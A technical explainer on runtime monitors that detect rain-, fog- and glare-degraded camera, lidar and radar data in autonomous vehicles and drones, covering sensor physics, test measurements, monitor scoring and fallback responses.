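# Detecting Weather-Degraded Sensor Data in Autonomous Drones and Vehicles

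## What a perception monitor does

Automated cars and drones act on a description of their surroundings, such as the positions of people and vehicles. A neural network, called the perception network, produces this description from camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Rain, fog, snow, spray and low sun can cause degraded input, which is sensor data that carries less information, or false information, even though every sensor is still running. A runtime monitor runs alongside the perception network and raises an alarm when the network's input or output is no longer reliable.

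Engineers add monitors because testing before release cannot cover every condition. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) explains that developers usually split one collection of images into a training set and a test set. A good test result is therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform in weather that the collection lacks. In the paper's account of monitoring, the robot responds to an alarm by handing control to a simpler and safer system, calling a human operator or entering a fail-safe mode.

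### One camera frame in fog

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian in fog. The fog weakens the light from the pedestrian and scatters other light into the lens, so the figure fades into grey. The lens focuses this light on an image sensor behind a mosaic of colour filters, and a processor rebuilds a full-colour picture from the sensor's readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that can arise along this chain, such as a damaged lens, dead pixels or an error in the processor. The camera in this example has no such fault, and its picture shows the fog correctly.

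The perception network in this example is an object detector. It proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps only the boxes that score above a preset threshold. Designers can set the threshold to best balance false detections against missed people, as in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023). If the threshold is 0.5 and the best box around the pedestrian scores 0.35, the software drops the box. The planner then receives an object list with no pedestrian and no record of the low-confidence detection. It maintains the vehicle's speed, and the steering and brake controllers follow the plan precisely. On a drone, the missing object might be a mast, and the flight controller would likewise hold its course.

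One missed frame rarely matters, because a tracker keeps track of objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the whole sequence lasts 1.4 seconds. Warning time is the time between an alarm and the moment when the hazard can no longer be avoided. An alarm raised only when the tracker lost the car would give at most half a second of warning time.

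Ordinary self-diagnosis does not catch this failure because a car can miss a pedestrian even when each of its components correctly reports no fault. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. Such a limit may produce hazardous behaviour only in a specific circumstance, called a "triggering condition", a term explained in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Possenti and colleagues place fog under ISO 21448.

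### A score, a threshold and a fallback

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways a detector's output can be wrong: a missing object, a ghost object, a wrong label or a wrong size. On the road, the system has no correct answer to compare the output with, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs. It combines these signs into a number called the score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The fallback is what the system does after the alarm.

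Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, combines all three in one design. A small network takes a single camera image and estimates the severity of twelve problems, among them fog, rain, glare and a blocked lens, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula then combines the severities $s_i$ into a health score:

$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{e_i}$$

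Aher sets the exponent $e_i$ higher for riskier problems, with 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. Fog alone at severity 0.3 gives a health score of $0.7^{1.30}$, or about 0.63, while a blocked lens alone at the same severity gives about 0.52. Scores between 0.6 and 0.9 are "degraded", and scores below 0.6 are "critical". In the fog, the car might lengthen its following distance. With the blocked lens, it might start a handover to the driver or a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe state. Because the formula multiplies the terms for each problem, one severe problem can make the whole score low, whereas an average would dilute its effect.

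The exponents and thresholds are design choices, and Aher notes that they must be recalibrated for each vehicle, camera position and operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of stated conditions, including weather, in which a system is designed to work.

### Input, internal activity and output

A monitor can derive its score from the network's input, internal activity or output. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts the published methods by these three sources. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) summarises a similar division in European aviation guidance.

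An input monitor examines the image itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for a network that finds the runway during landing. It computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and it rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Because such a monitor doesn't use the network, a safety team can develop it without access to the network, but it can't detect whether the network copes with the image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes input monitoring as effective where the operational design domain (ODD) is clear and the network is reliable inside it.

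Monitors of internal activity use the intermediate values that the network's layers compute. One method records the range of these values on training images that the network handled correctly, then raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside that range. Another method predicts errors from these values. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an object detector had missed an object in the current frame. The most informative layer differed between their two driving datasets. Choosing a layer is a general difficulty, since Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on which one to use.

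An output monitor checks whether the results are plausible. For example, a car that appears, vanishes and reappears in successive frames is suspect. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design that compares the objects several different networks detect within a zone around the vehicle and excludes inconsistent results. The comparison fails if fog hides a pedestrian from all the networks at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables safeguards that designers assumed would fail separately. Checking the results against radar lowers that risk, because bad weather affects radar much less than it affects cameras.

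Some newer systems have no object list to check. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested a driving model that produces a planned path and a written reason for it. Dense synthetic fog changed the wording of the reason in 34% of 1,996 scenarios. Across all the disturbances tested, the path shifted about five times as far when the reason changed as when it stayed the same. A changed reason looks promising as an alarm signal, but the test compared each foggy image with its clear original, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

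### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Discussions of monitoring often conflate four conditions: the drone or vehicle is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the sensor input is out-of-distribution, the perception output is wrong, and the situation is dangerous. In bad weather, each of the first three can occur without the one after it.

A delivery drone's ODD may require one kilometre of visibility even though its network was trained on images with thicker fog. At 600 metres' visibility, the drone would be outside its ODD, but its camera images would still resemble its training images. Dario and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a public set of runway images. Only 64% of the training images fell inside their landing ODD, though they checked the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather.

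An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data on which the network was trained, but the network may still interpret it correctly. When Dario and colleagues added heavy synthetic fog to their test images, the input monitor rejected 95% of them, although the runway detector was wrong on only 29%. The monitor discarded a correct result for two-thirds of all the images.

A wrong output can be harmless. For example, if rain makes the detector miss a car parked behind a crash barrier, the error has no consequences. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* treats a missed object as hazardous only when it lies inside a region of interest.

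Finally, a situation can be dangerous even when the output is correct. A car may detect a lorry perfectly while following it too closely on a wet road. Danger can also arise in good weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulation with no rain, fog or cloud in which a partly hidden object led to late detection and a potentially unsafe situation at 30 miles per hour.

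A perception monitor should be judged by whether it catches the network's wrong outputs. Spotting unfamiliar images is not enough, because networks also fail on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that separates familiar from unfamiliar images without mistakes. In most of their tests, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or pixelated, which is the closest their tests came to weather. The percentages do not carry over to driving, because the tests used small everyday photographs and house numbers, but the same reasoning applies.

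### Counting misses and false alarms

These invented counts describe a monitor over 1,000 camera frames:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 |

A miss is a frame on which the monitor should have raised an alarm but did not, and there are 20 here. A false alarm is one raised while the network was working well enough, and there are 90. The detection rate is the share of wrong frames that set off an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of the other frames that set off an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Even at that rate, more than half of the 170 alarms are false, and at ten frames per second a false alarm occurs almost once a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones but would delay the warning.

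All these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher alarm score than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 100 wrong and 900 right frames form 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one right frame. If the wrong frame has the higher alarm score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9.

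A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many errors at the threshold in use. In one of Keser and Knoll's comparisons, their own method had the best AUROC, 0.91, but missed 21% of the frames with errors, while a simpler method with an AUROC of 0.89 missed 6%. False alarms are just as hard to avoid. Dario and colleagues ran an ODD monitor, an input monitor and an internal monitor in series on images without added fog or noise. Together they caught 48% of the detector's errors but also rejected 39% of the images on which it was right. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

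### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The detector's confidence score can't reveal the missed pedestrian in the example, because the detector scores only the boxes it outputs. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines a missed object as one with no matching detection, so there is no score to check. The average confidence of the remaining boxes can even rise when the detector stops detecting faint, distant objects.

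The boxes a detector does draw can have misleading confidence scores. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which examines pedestrian detection in difficult weather, shows false detections with confidence as high as 0.8. Cheng and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit. The classifier's last step makes the probabilities of the ten digits add up to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

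Confidence also warns late. Aher gradually degraded images and recorded when each signal crossed its alarm threshold. The detector's average confidence followed its accuracy closely but gave no warning before accuracy had dropped by a fifth. The health score warned earlier, by an average of 0.47 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. How many seconds of warning that provides depends on how fast the fog thickens. Confidence still carries some information. In Keser and Knoll's tests, it ranked last by AUROC on one dataset and second on the other.

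### What the vehicle does after an alarm

A car that always brakes to a stop would be safe in a narrow sense but useless. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules this out as a trivial solution and calls for corrections that disturb normal operation as little as possible.

In a car with a supervising driver, the system can slow the car, lengthen the following distance, switch off some functions, warn the driver or hand over control. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover is itself hazardous in situations that require a fast reaction.

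A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. It can slow down, rely on other sensors, request help from a remote operator, pull over or brake to a stop. It can also switch to a simpler controller, which engineers call runtime assurance. But emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and simple controllers are hard to build because they also depend on locating obstacles.

A drone can slow down, hover, climb, turn back, divert, hand over to a remote pilot or land, but it cannot simply stop as a car can at the roadside. A multirotor drone drains its battery while it hovers and the wind pushes at it, and a conventional fixed-wing drone cannot hover at all. Because energy is limited, a flight home that was possible at the first alarm may be impossible a few minutes later. Landing solves the energy problem but requires ground that is free of people. Ferreira and colleagues name emergency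 landing as a task in which a drone needs a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, but the fog that set off the alarm can also prevent that network from detecting them.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about monitors covers part of how weather leads to harm. Physical measurements show how much signal a sensor loses in fog or rain, but not how a network processes the signal that remains. Experiments on recorded data allow exact counts of misses and false alarms, but the recording does not change when the vehicle brakes. A simulation does respond to the vehicle's actions, but its weather is artificial. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Flight and field tests combine real weather with real motion, usually for a few hours in a few places. Accident records, including those behind the US investigation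 of Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility, show what went wrong in everyday use but rarely how often a monitor prevented harm. Anyone who wants to rely on a monitor has to combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

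## Measurements of sensors in rain, fog, snow and glare

Weather degrades a sensor's signal both in the air and on the sensor's window. Droplets and snowflakes weaken light or radio waves on their way to the sensor and scatter some of them back as false signals. Water, ice or dirt on the window degrades the signal further. Test reports usually give only the conditions in the air, as a rain rate in millimetres per hour or a visibility in metres.

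*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent measurements in rain and fog. At an outdoor test site in Cardington, England, the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office aimed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and ran them around the clock from January 2022 to March 2024. The site logged 1,062 hours of rain and 206 hours with visibility below one kilometre, but the published analysis covers only a few selected days, including one with very heavy rain and two with fog.

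### How fog removes contrast

A camera image shows an object only if its brightness differs from the background. Take an object of brightness $L_0$ in front of a grey, foggy horizon of brightness $L_h$. Fog lets through a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of the object's light over a distance $d$, where the extinction coefficient $\beta$ expresses how dense the fog is. The fog also scatters daylight into the same line of sight, so the camera receives

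$$L(d) = L_0 e^{-\beta d} + L_h (1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Contrast is the difference from the background divided by the background, $(L - L_h)/L_h$. Inserting $L(d)$ gives

$$C(d) = C_0 e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. That distance is $\ln 20/\beta$, or about $3.0/\beta$. Other authors use a 2% limit, which gives $3.912/\beta$ and makes the same fog appear 30% more transparent. Visibility figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the limits match.

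Suppose $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of 100 metres at the 5% limit. A pedestrian in dark clothes has a clear-air contrast of 0.5, and the object detector needs a contrast of at least 0.1. The detection distance is then

$$d = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_{\min})}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 5}{0.03} \approx 54 \text{ metres}$$

When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian in a grey coat with a clear-air contrast of 0.2 becomes detectable only at 23 metres. If visibility drops to 50 metres, this distance halves. A monitor that measures only visibility can't determine the detection distance, which also depends on the object's contrast and is the figure to compare with the stopping distance.

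The exponential also falls fastest at the start, so light fog can do a lot of harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) added synthetic fog in increasing levels to drone-detection images. The lightest level caused about a third of the total loss in detection accuracy, and the third level brought this to roughly 70%. The detector missed drones mostly because their confidence scores fell below the threshold, while the boxes it still drew stayed in the right place. An alarm set for thick fog would go off after most of the accuracy had already been lost.

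### Drops on the lens

On 20 October 2022, Cardington had a cloudburst that peaked at 112 mm/h and, later, several hours of light rain below 7 mm/h. Smith and colleagues measured image sharpness as the finest detail at which the camera kept half of the contrast. During the cloudburst, sharpness fell as the rain rate rose. During the light rain, it held steady for about half an hour, until drops formed on the window of the camera housing. Sharpness then became erratic and was at times worse than during the cloudburst.

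The real effect was probably larger, because the analysis left out images in which drops hid the target completely. The cloudburst also peaked before sunrise, when the target was too dark to measure well, so the comparison provides little evidence about the heaviest rain. Even so, a rain gauge would clearly have been a poor guide to this camera's state.

Manufacturers try to remove drops from the sensors. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes automated cleaning and heating elements to keep them clear, but gives no measurements of how well they work.

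### Glare

Glare can give a pixel so much light that it records its maximum value, and no later processing can recover what was behind the glare. In fog at Cardington, the camera began to overexpose the white parts of its target as the morning light changed, and its sharpness readings became unstable even though the fog was clearing. Ritter (2025), in slides for a lidar conference, describes a stereo camera whose night-time image didn't show pedestrians next to a dazzling headlight.

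### Motion blur

Motion blur depends on how far the image moves across the sensor during one exposure. The Cardington cameras and targets stood still, so they provide no measurements of it, but one camera's geometry allows an estimate. Each of its pixels covers 3.6 millimetres at 30 metres. A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. This blurs the image of the pedestrian by about 4 pixels, which is harmless because that image is about 140 pixels wide.

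Rotation causes more blur. If a drone carrying the same camera turns at 30 degrees per second, everything in the picture smears over about 44 pixels. Weather adds to the blur indirectly, because dark clouds require longer exposures and gusts shake the aircraft.

### Lidar returns from droplets and snowflakes

Fog weakens a lidar's laser pulse on the way out and on the way back, so the echo from an object at distance $r$ is multiplied by $e^{-2\beta r}$. If the fog from the example above weakens laser light as much as visible light, an object 50 metres away returns 5% of its clear-air echo.

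Droplets and snowflakes also return echoes, which appear as points in empty air. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025) reports that false returns from rain and snow are scattered at random and thin out with distance. Dense fog, dust and fine mist often produce a "wall" of points at the edge of the cloud. *SnowRemovalNet* (2026) adds that returns from snow are weaker than most others and that heavy snowfall concentrates them close to the sensor, where flakes reflect the pulse before it reaches its target.

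*Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews range losses measured by other groups. Rain of 45 mm/h cut the distance at which a lidar recognised objects by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a lidar returned no points from beyond 20 metres. The review also cites a 25% loss of range in fog, but this figure means little because the review doesn't give the visibility. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the probability of detecting distant objects in heavy rain below 50%.

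Newer equipment has not removed the problem. Ritter compares tests from 2016, in fog with 50 to 60 metres' visibility, with tests from 2024 and finds that conventional sensors still degrade strongly. Pedestrians about 30 metres from the vehicle appeared in neither the lidar data nor the ordinary camera image. Only a thermal camera or a gated camera showed them. (A gated camera opens its shutter just when light from its own flash returns from a chosen distance, which excludes most of the light scattered by nearby fog.)

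The number of points on an object is an unreliable sign of degraded data. At Cardington, echoes from a target weakened in heavy rain and in fog, but the number of points on the target rose. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wet surface scattered light more widely. Echo strength was the better indicator in fog. It followed visibility closely when visibility was below about 750 metres and hardly changed above that.

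### Radar in rain and fog

Automotive radar mostly works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of roughly 4 millimetres. *FogDrive* reports that fog droplets measure 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres, and particles so much smaller than the wavelength barely disturb the wave. Lidar wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets, so fog scatters laser light strongly. Raindrops can be several millimetres across, so rain affects radar much more than fog does.

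Rain attenuates the radar echo. At Cardington, the echo from a target 175 metres away lost 0.157 decibels for each additional mm/h of rain, so rain of 10 mm/h reduces its power by 1.6 decibels, or about 30%. In the cloudburst, which included some hail, the echo dropped by 20 decibels, to one hundredth of its power, and the target almost disappeared. Readings from most targets varied by about 1 decibel even on a dry, overcast day, so light rain barely stands out from the radar's normal variation.

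Rain also reflects part of the radar wave straight back. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that the strength of this backscatter depends on rain rate, radar frequency and drop size. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that intense rain creates false echoes at short range, which the tracking software has to filter out. Dust and smoke have minimal effect on radar, according to *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024).

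The third effect is the film of water on the sensor cover. During a fog in March 2022, visibility at Cardington stayed roughly constant from 3 a.m., but the radar signal kept falling through the morning. The amount of water in the air didn't explain the decline either, so Smith and colleagues attribute it to moisture building up on the radar and its targets. Measurements from a separate radio link across the site, whose signal passed through the walls of two protective boxes, support this explanation. In rain, the link lost far more power than the drops in the air could account for, and it took longer than the radar to recover afterwards.

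Radar is therefore the most robust of the three sensors in fog, but water on the sensor cover still affects it. *FogDrive* adds fog to its camera and lidar data and leaves its radar data clean, because fog in the air hardly affects radar at this wavelength. The radar data therefore leave out the effect of a wet cover, so a monitor that uses radar to check the camera will perform better on this dataset than it would with a wet radar.

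### Artificial weather and real weather

Chambers and test tracks let engineers repeat the same weather, but the setting on the control panel isn't always what the sensor gets. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite calibration measurements from two European facilities:

| Facility | Rain rate set (mm/h) | Average rate measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
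| CARISSMA outdoor track, Germany | 10 | 8.7 |
| | 25 | 17.4 |
| | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN platform, France | 17 | 19 |
| | 50 | 39 |
| | 101 | 83 |
| | 175 | 139 |

Rain also varies within a facility. Xia and colleagues sampled 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Under one setting, two paths through this area corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain. Such differences can distort a sensor's results. In one experiment they cite, a lidar lost points on a target as the rain grew heavier but regained some at 120 mm/h, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops.

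The length of the rain field also matters. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) used sprinklers on the CARISSMA track that covered up to 112 metres at 10 mm/h, but only 56 metres at 25 mm/h and 28 metres at 50 mm/h. A beam crossing the whole field passed through about as much rain at 50 mm/h as at 25 mm/h, and only a quarter more than at 10 mm/h. A sensor that works through 28 metres of rain at 50 mm/h may fail when equally intense rain falls along a whole street.

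A related weakness of fog chambers is that they aim for uniform fog, whereas natural fog is patchy. *Fog-FWL* (2026) placed machine-made fog directly in front of parked vehicles and compared the lidar echoes with and without it. The fog weakened some rays much more than others, so parts of a vehicle disappeared from the lidar data while the rest remained. An average visibility for the whole scene would not reveal such gaps. In the paper's hardest class, the rays that hit the vehicle kept on average less than 40% of their clear-air strength.

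Even fog in a test chamber is only roughly uniform. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled CARISSMA's indoor hall with fog until visibility was about 8 metres and recorded as it cleared. Contact with the cold floor and walls set the fog moving, and the readings fluctuated so much that the team recommends averaging them over at least 30 seconds.

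The outdoor site had little extreme fog or snow. Because nothing moved, it also had no road spray and no drops pushed across a sensor by the airflow from its motion.

### What a monitor can measure for itself

The Cardington results suggest that a vehicle should not rely on the rain rate and visibility in a weather report to predict how well its sensors will work, or to check whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). Even with five drop-measuring instruments on one field, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 mm/h in the heaviest rain, and a vehicle on the road will have coarser data. Smith and colleagues conclude that a system relying on weather data would have to set very cautious limits, and they suggest that the vehicle could assess the state of its own sensors instead.

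Contrast is the simplest of several camera and lidar measurements that can reveal degraded data, and it can also be used to estimate visibility. Fog dims the light from a white lane marking and the road beside it, and adds the same scattered light to both. Their difference in brightness therefore shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the fog's extinction coefficient. Suppose the difference is 40 units at 10 metres and 22 units at 30 metres. Then $\beta$ is $\ln(40/22)/20$, or about 0.03 per metre, and visibility, which is about $3/\beta$, is 100 metres. The calculation assumes even lighting, pixel values proportional to brightness and equally clean paint, so worn paint in the distance would be mistaken for fog.

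A lidar monitor can count returns in the first few metres around the vehicle, where the air should be mostly empty. Many weak, scattered points suggest snow or rain, and a dense wall of points suggests fog, mist or dust. The count alone does not give the sensor's remaining range.

#### A visibility estimator

Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, goes a step further and turns the near-range returns into a distance. The method uses two lidars on the roof of a car and works as follows:

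1. A neural network labels each lidar point as fog or as a real object.
2. The software keeps only the fog points between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensor.
3. It plots the logarithm of their intensity against distance and fits a straight line. Because light crosses the fog twice, the slope of the line is $-2\beta$.
4. It takes the median $\beta$ over eleven frames, the current one and five on either side, to suppress noise.
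5. It divides 3.912 by $\beta$ to obtain a "maximum detection range".

In two recordings in heavy fog, $\beta$ was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which gives a range of 17 to 19 metres. Lee also applied the method to 352 frames from another research group's vehicle, which carried an instrument that measures how strongly fog attenuates light. The correlation between the method's $\beta$ values and the instrument's was 0.78. Processing takes 60 to 70 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to keep up with the lidar, but waiting for five later frames would add a delay of about a third of a second.

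The conversion from fog density to detection range is weaker. Lee calls 3.912 the constant for 5% contrast, but it is the constant for 2%. With the 5% constant, the formula would give about 14 metres for the same fog. More importantly, the formula describes how contrast fades for an observer, and a laser echo follows a different law.

Lee tested the range estimate by driving towards a stationary car in fog and recording the distance at which an object detector first found it, which ranged from 27 to 47 metres. A regression predicted this distance with an average error of 2 metres from four inputs: $\beta$, the range estimate, the number of fog points and the quality of the line fit. With $\beta$ or the range estimate alone, however, the prediction was barely better than a baseline that used no measurements. The method is untested in thin fog, where an early warning would be most useful.

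#### A blockage detector

Dirt or a drop on the window stays in the same place in the image while the scene behind it moves, and a blockage detector can use this difference. A simple version divides the image into 160 tiles and measures how much fine detail each tile contains and how much it changes from one frame to the next. If both stay low for two seconds while the vehicle is moving, the detector marks the tile as blocked. Twelve marked tiles would mean 7.5% of the image is blocked, and the monitor raises an alarm when this share exceeds a chosen limit.

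Clear sky, smooth tarmac and darkness can mislead this design because they also produce tiles with little detail or change, so the detector needs to know what each part of the image normally looks like. It also cannot work while the vehicle stands still. A thin film of condensation blurs the whole image, and the detector may mistake this for fog. The total area covered can also be misleading, since one drop in front of the distant road may hide a pedestrian while a larger patch over the sky hides nothing. A safer limit would give more weight to the tiles where distant people and vehicles appear.

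### Where weather fits among sensor faults

A monitor may also have to distinguish weather from a broken sensor, because the right response differs. Cleaning helps with mud but not with dead pixels. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by cause into five categories:

- **Hardware:** damaged or ageing parts, such as a cracked lens or a weakening laser.
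- **Environmental:** outside influences, including rain, fog, snow, glare, condensation and dirt on the window.
- **Calibration:** errors in a sensor's settings or alignment, for example after vibration has shifted it.
- **Software:** errors inside the sensor's own processing, such as lost or delayed frames.
- **Synergistic:** combinations of causes, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture.

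Weather belongs mainly in the environmental category, which also includes non-weather causes such as interference from other vehicles' lidars. It appears in the synergistic category too, for instance when fog coincides with a faulty scanning mechanism. Together they create shifting blind spots that are hard to tell from normal variation in a scene.

The taxonomy comes with a fault injection toolkit, software that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data. It has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of these, 34 belong to the environmental category. Most faults come in four severities, from mild to extreme, and last for a chosen sequence of frames. Mud keeps the same pattern throughout the sequence, while passing disturbances change with every frame. The toolkit labels each altered frame with the fault and its severity, so researchers can count the faults a monitor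 detects and measure how quickly it detects them.

Some of the weather routines use the physics described above. The lidar fog routine multiplies echo strength by $e^{-2\beta r}$ and deletes echoes from beyond the visibility distance. The radar rain routine uses a standard formula, $\gamma = kR^{\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is the loss in decibels per kilometre, $R$ is the rain rate, and $k$ and $\alpha$ depend on the wave's frequency and polarisation.

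Nobody has yet calibrated the toolkit's severity levels against real degraded sensors, so its "severe" fog doesn't correspond to any particular fog on a road. Possenti and colleagues advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The toolkit also handles the three sensors separately, so to simulate a common-cause failure, such as fog degrading the camera and lidar together, a user has to schedule matching faults in both recordings.

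### From a weaker signal to a wrong result

The same loss of signal can affect two networks very differently. Fadl and colleagues ran two object detectors, YOLO11 and DETR, on the same chamber images and recorded each detector's confidence score for classifying a pedestrian dummy as a person. They discarded detections that scored below 0.5.

| Weather | Distance to dummy | YOLO11 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
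| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | not detected | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | not detected | 0.87 |
| Fog, visibility about 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

In the heaviest rain, one network failed to detect the dummy at 40 metres, while the other still detected it with high confidence. In fog, both networks easily detected the dummy at a distance equal to the visibility, which is surprising because it should have kept only about 5% of its contrast at that distance. Either the networks need very little contrast, or the fog was thinner between the camera and the dummy than at the visibility meter.

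The test used one motionless dummy and reported only confidence, so it cannot provide error rates for either network. It does show that a monitor's alarm threshold has to suit the network it is used with. With a rain limit chosen for DETR, YOLO11 would have missed the dummy without an alarm. A limit chosen for YOLO11 would have stopped a vehicle running DETR while DETR could still detect the dummy.

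## Experiments on recorded camera images

Researchers test most camera monitors on recorded, labeled images. They choose images taken in bad weather, or add fog, rain or noise to clear ones, and run both the perception network and the monitor on them. Some count how often the monitor's alarms coincide with the network's errors. Others count only how often the monitor tells bad-weather images from clear ones, which is easier and reveals less about safety.

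### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the perception network, so it becomes good at rebuilding those scenes and no others. During operation, the monitor compares each of the $n$ pixels $x_i$ with its rebuilt value $\hat{x}_i$ and averages the squared differences:

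$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the rebuilt pixels are typically off by 0.05, the score is 0.0025. If raindrops on the lens raise the typical error to 0.2, the score rises to 0.04, sixteen times as high.

Fog is harder to detect by reconstruction error. It removes fine detail, and a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild, so a foggy street can get a lower score than a clear one full of leaves and railings. *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Goyal, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early study of fog and rain, compared three scores on driving images and checked each against the errors of a network that estimates depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Reconstruction error was unreliable, failing in some scenarios to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

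The other two scores separated them fairly well and correlated strongly with the depth network's error. One, likelihood regret, readjusts part of the autoencoder to the single image being scored and measures how much the fit improves. A large improvement means the image was unfamiliar. The other measures the image's distance from the training images.

Autoencoders can still be useful within limits. *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Lohdefink, 2020) derived a mismatch score from an autoencoder and compared it with the output quality of a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or person. The two measures ranked images in much the same order, but only up to a threshold that depended on the training images.

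### Mahalanobis distance

A monitor can also describe each image by a list of features $x$ and measure how far it lies from the training average $\mu$. An ordinary distance ignores the fact that some features vary more than others and that some vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both by using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records these variations:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

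Take two features, brightness and contrast, which are cheap enough to compute even in flight. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average contrast of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. Sunny scenes are both brighter and richer in contrast, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}100\\40\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}400 & 160\\160 & 100\end{pmatrix}$$

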